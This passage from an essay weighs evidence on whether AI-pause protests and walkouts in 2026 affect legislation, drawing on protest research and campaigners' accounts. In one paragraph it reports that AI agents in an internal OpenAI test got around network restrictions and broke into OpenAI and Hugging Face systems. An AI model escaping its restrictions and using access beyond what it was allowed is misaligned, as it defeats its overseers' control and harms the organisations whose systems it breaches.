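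Fifty small walkouts resemble the Tea Party protests more closely than one big march does, but the same method could not detect their effect on votes. If 5,000 people took part nationwide and each brought in 12.6 votes, rain that cancelled every walkout would have reduced the vote by an average of 0.018 percent of residents. The standard error in the Tea Party study was 0.30, about 16 times as large. If a study of the walkouts found no effect on votes, we would therefore still not know whether they had worked.

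### A year with too many causes

If Congress passes a law next year to slow AI development, campaigners could point to the series of protests that preceded it, but many other events of 2026 also made such a law more likely.

In July, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* mentions the break-in and a United Nations scientific panel's warning that safeguards can't keep pace as background to the November march. On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. The bill is almost exactly what the July marchers wanted, but it also followed the break-in.

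People inside the industry then issued warnings, which Irreplaceable collected to promote its walkout. On 8 September Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. On 10 September Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down". On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace, and on 14 September Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that humanity could lose control of the future to AI.

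The industry clearly influenced the protesters. Irreplaceable used the insiders' words to recruit marchers, and Africanews links the September protest to OpenAI's disclosure of six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. In KTVU's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026), the organiser Max Blair welcomes the pressure from politicians and company heads and says public support must now be added. Trazzi told Africanews that industry leaders had already asked the US government for regulation and been refused. Protest may also have influenced the insiders, some of whom had to walk past it on their way to work, but they gave their warnings after an incident that was an obvious reason to speak.

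If a new law passed after protests, that would be weak evidence that the protests caused it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the incidents and warnings alone gave the law a 30 percent chance of passing, and the protests raised that to 33 percent. If it passed, the chance that it needed the protests would be 3 in 33, or about 9 percent, assuming that protest never blocks a law that would otherwise pass. An observer who saw only the marches and the law couldn't distinguish this case from one in which the protests accounted for most of the 33 percent. If no law passed, that would be equally weak evidence that the protests had no effect, because the law would usually fail even if they had raised its chances by three points.

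Campaigners could produce better evidence themselves. If people in more towns volunteered to host Irreplaceable's walkouts than it could support, it could choose at random which towns went first. It could then compare calls to representatives, local news stories and new members in those towns with the same outcomes in the towns still waiting. Fifty towns would be far too few to measure an effect on votes, but they might be enough for outcomes that a local event can change a lot.

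### The case for a movement

Da Rui and Fournes argue that experts have already explained the danger well and that policy organisations have written good proposals. They think the campaign still lacks a group of voters who make it politically safe for a sympathetic legislator to act. Without that group, they say, a legislator who is convinced by a briefing will still do nothing and return to the issues her constituents write about. They call the work of organising these voters badly neglected, because PauseAI has spent under $600,000 since 2023 on activities in more than 15 countries.

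They base part of this on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that a movement impresses politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Wouters and Walgrave tested much the same four qualities on Belgian politicians. Numbers and unity had clear effects, but the effect of commitment, which da Rui and Fournes consider especially important, could have been due to chance. The "small" march in that experiment had about 500 people, as many as the February event in London attracted all day. But the small march had fallen short of expectations, whereas the London event was much bigger than the one before it.

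The experiment also suggests that a broad coalition can lose influence with politicians if its demand is unclear. Outside DeepMind, Fournes told the February marchers that it might be time to listen when people with such different concerns all say "slow down". A politician might instead see one sign about human extinction and another about water, and wonder what the crowd wants. In the experiment, a tenfold increase in size raised politicians' willingness to act by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and a united message raised it by 0.35. If each doubling has the same effect, doubling a crowd adds only about 0.13, so a coalition that doubles turnout but loses its united message would lose more than it gains. However, the experiment tested one invented march about asylum, which is weak evidence about AI protests.

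There is more direct evidence that campaigners can get meetings with politicians. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed with the group how a code of practice could be extended to AI that companies use internally, and several attendees later met their own representatives. A comment under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* describes a volunteer in Tasmania whose MP offered a meeting in response to a single letter. These are the campaigners' own accounts, and they concern access to politicians rather than any change in policy. The Tasmanian case also involved no protest, so it is better evidence for letter-writing than for protest.

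Da Rui and Fournes add that a movement has to exist before a crisis to be ready for the masses of new people it brings in. The Tea Party is somewhat of a counterexample, since activists went from a television outburst to more than 500 rallies in about two months, though they could draw on existing conservative networks. The summer of 2026 was also a rough test of the claim. After a serious incident and startling public warnings from the laboratories, the San Francisco protests of September and October drew only dozens of people. Irreplaceable organised walkouts in 50 places within three months of its launch, which shows that a new group can spread quickly, but nobody has shown that large numbers of people took part. PauseAI could answer that it lacked the money to take advantage of that summer's events.

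The Tea Party and the Townsend Plan both seem to have changed what legislators did, which supports the claim that an organised constituency sometimes has this effect. The evidence can't support da Rui and Fournes's stronger claim that a movement for a pause is "probably decisive", because nobody has studied a reform movement whose success depended on rival companies and governments stopping together.

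### Polarisation, access and wasted effort

One of the objections that Da Rui and Fournes take most seriously is that a mass movement could drift into general hostility to AI, polarise the issue and end up doing harm. One early sign of a partisan reaction is a post on a conservative blog, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), which put "protests" in quotation marks when describing events in San Francisco, in Poland and at an OpenAI office in Bellevue. A single blog post is weak evidence of what Republican voters think, but it is the kind of reaction that Hunter Glenn, an organiser of the September march, hoped to avoid when he told Africanews that AI safety should be a bipartisan issue.

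The polling evidence gives some reason to think that marches themselves would not polarise opinion on AI. Most of the movements that Gethin and Pons studied barely changed opinion in either direction, and Wasow's evidence that protest lost votes comes from riots. Politicians and parties could still polarise opinion if the campaign's best-known allies all come from one side, because voters often take their view of a new issue from the party they already support. This concern is reasonable, but none of the protest studies tests it for an issue that starts without a party label.

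Policy organisations, as well as protesters, worry about losing access to officials. An official who associates AI safety with people blocking a gate may stop returning calls from anyone who mentions extinction. Da Rui and Fournes partly agree, saying that a group like theirs would lose its credibility if people came to see it as a band of rebels, and would make things harder for everyone else. The Belgian experiments suggest that politicians don't mind peaceful marches and respond better to them than to violent ones. PauseAI's meetings in Brussels also suggest that politicians don't mind peaceful protest, though those who accept such invitations are the ones least likely to be put off by it.

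The evidence for Stop AI's blockades is weaker. The M25 study found that support rose slightly for a moderate group but not for the policies the protesters wanted, and climate action was already popular in that country. Other experiments found that extreme tactics also reduced support for the cause itself. Support for a pause on AI may be broad but shallow, and shallow support is probably easier to lose.

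The remaining objection is that the money and volunteers could do more good elsewhere. PauseAI's spending averages about $13,000 per country per year, so it would not need to achieve much to be worth the cost. But the same could be said of almost any cheap effort against a large enough danger, including the letters and briefings that compete for the same volunteers. The protest studies can't be used to rank these options, because none of them measured what the organisers would have achieved by spending the day on something else.
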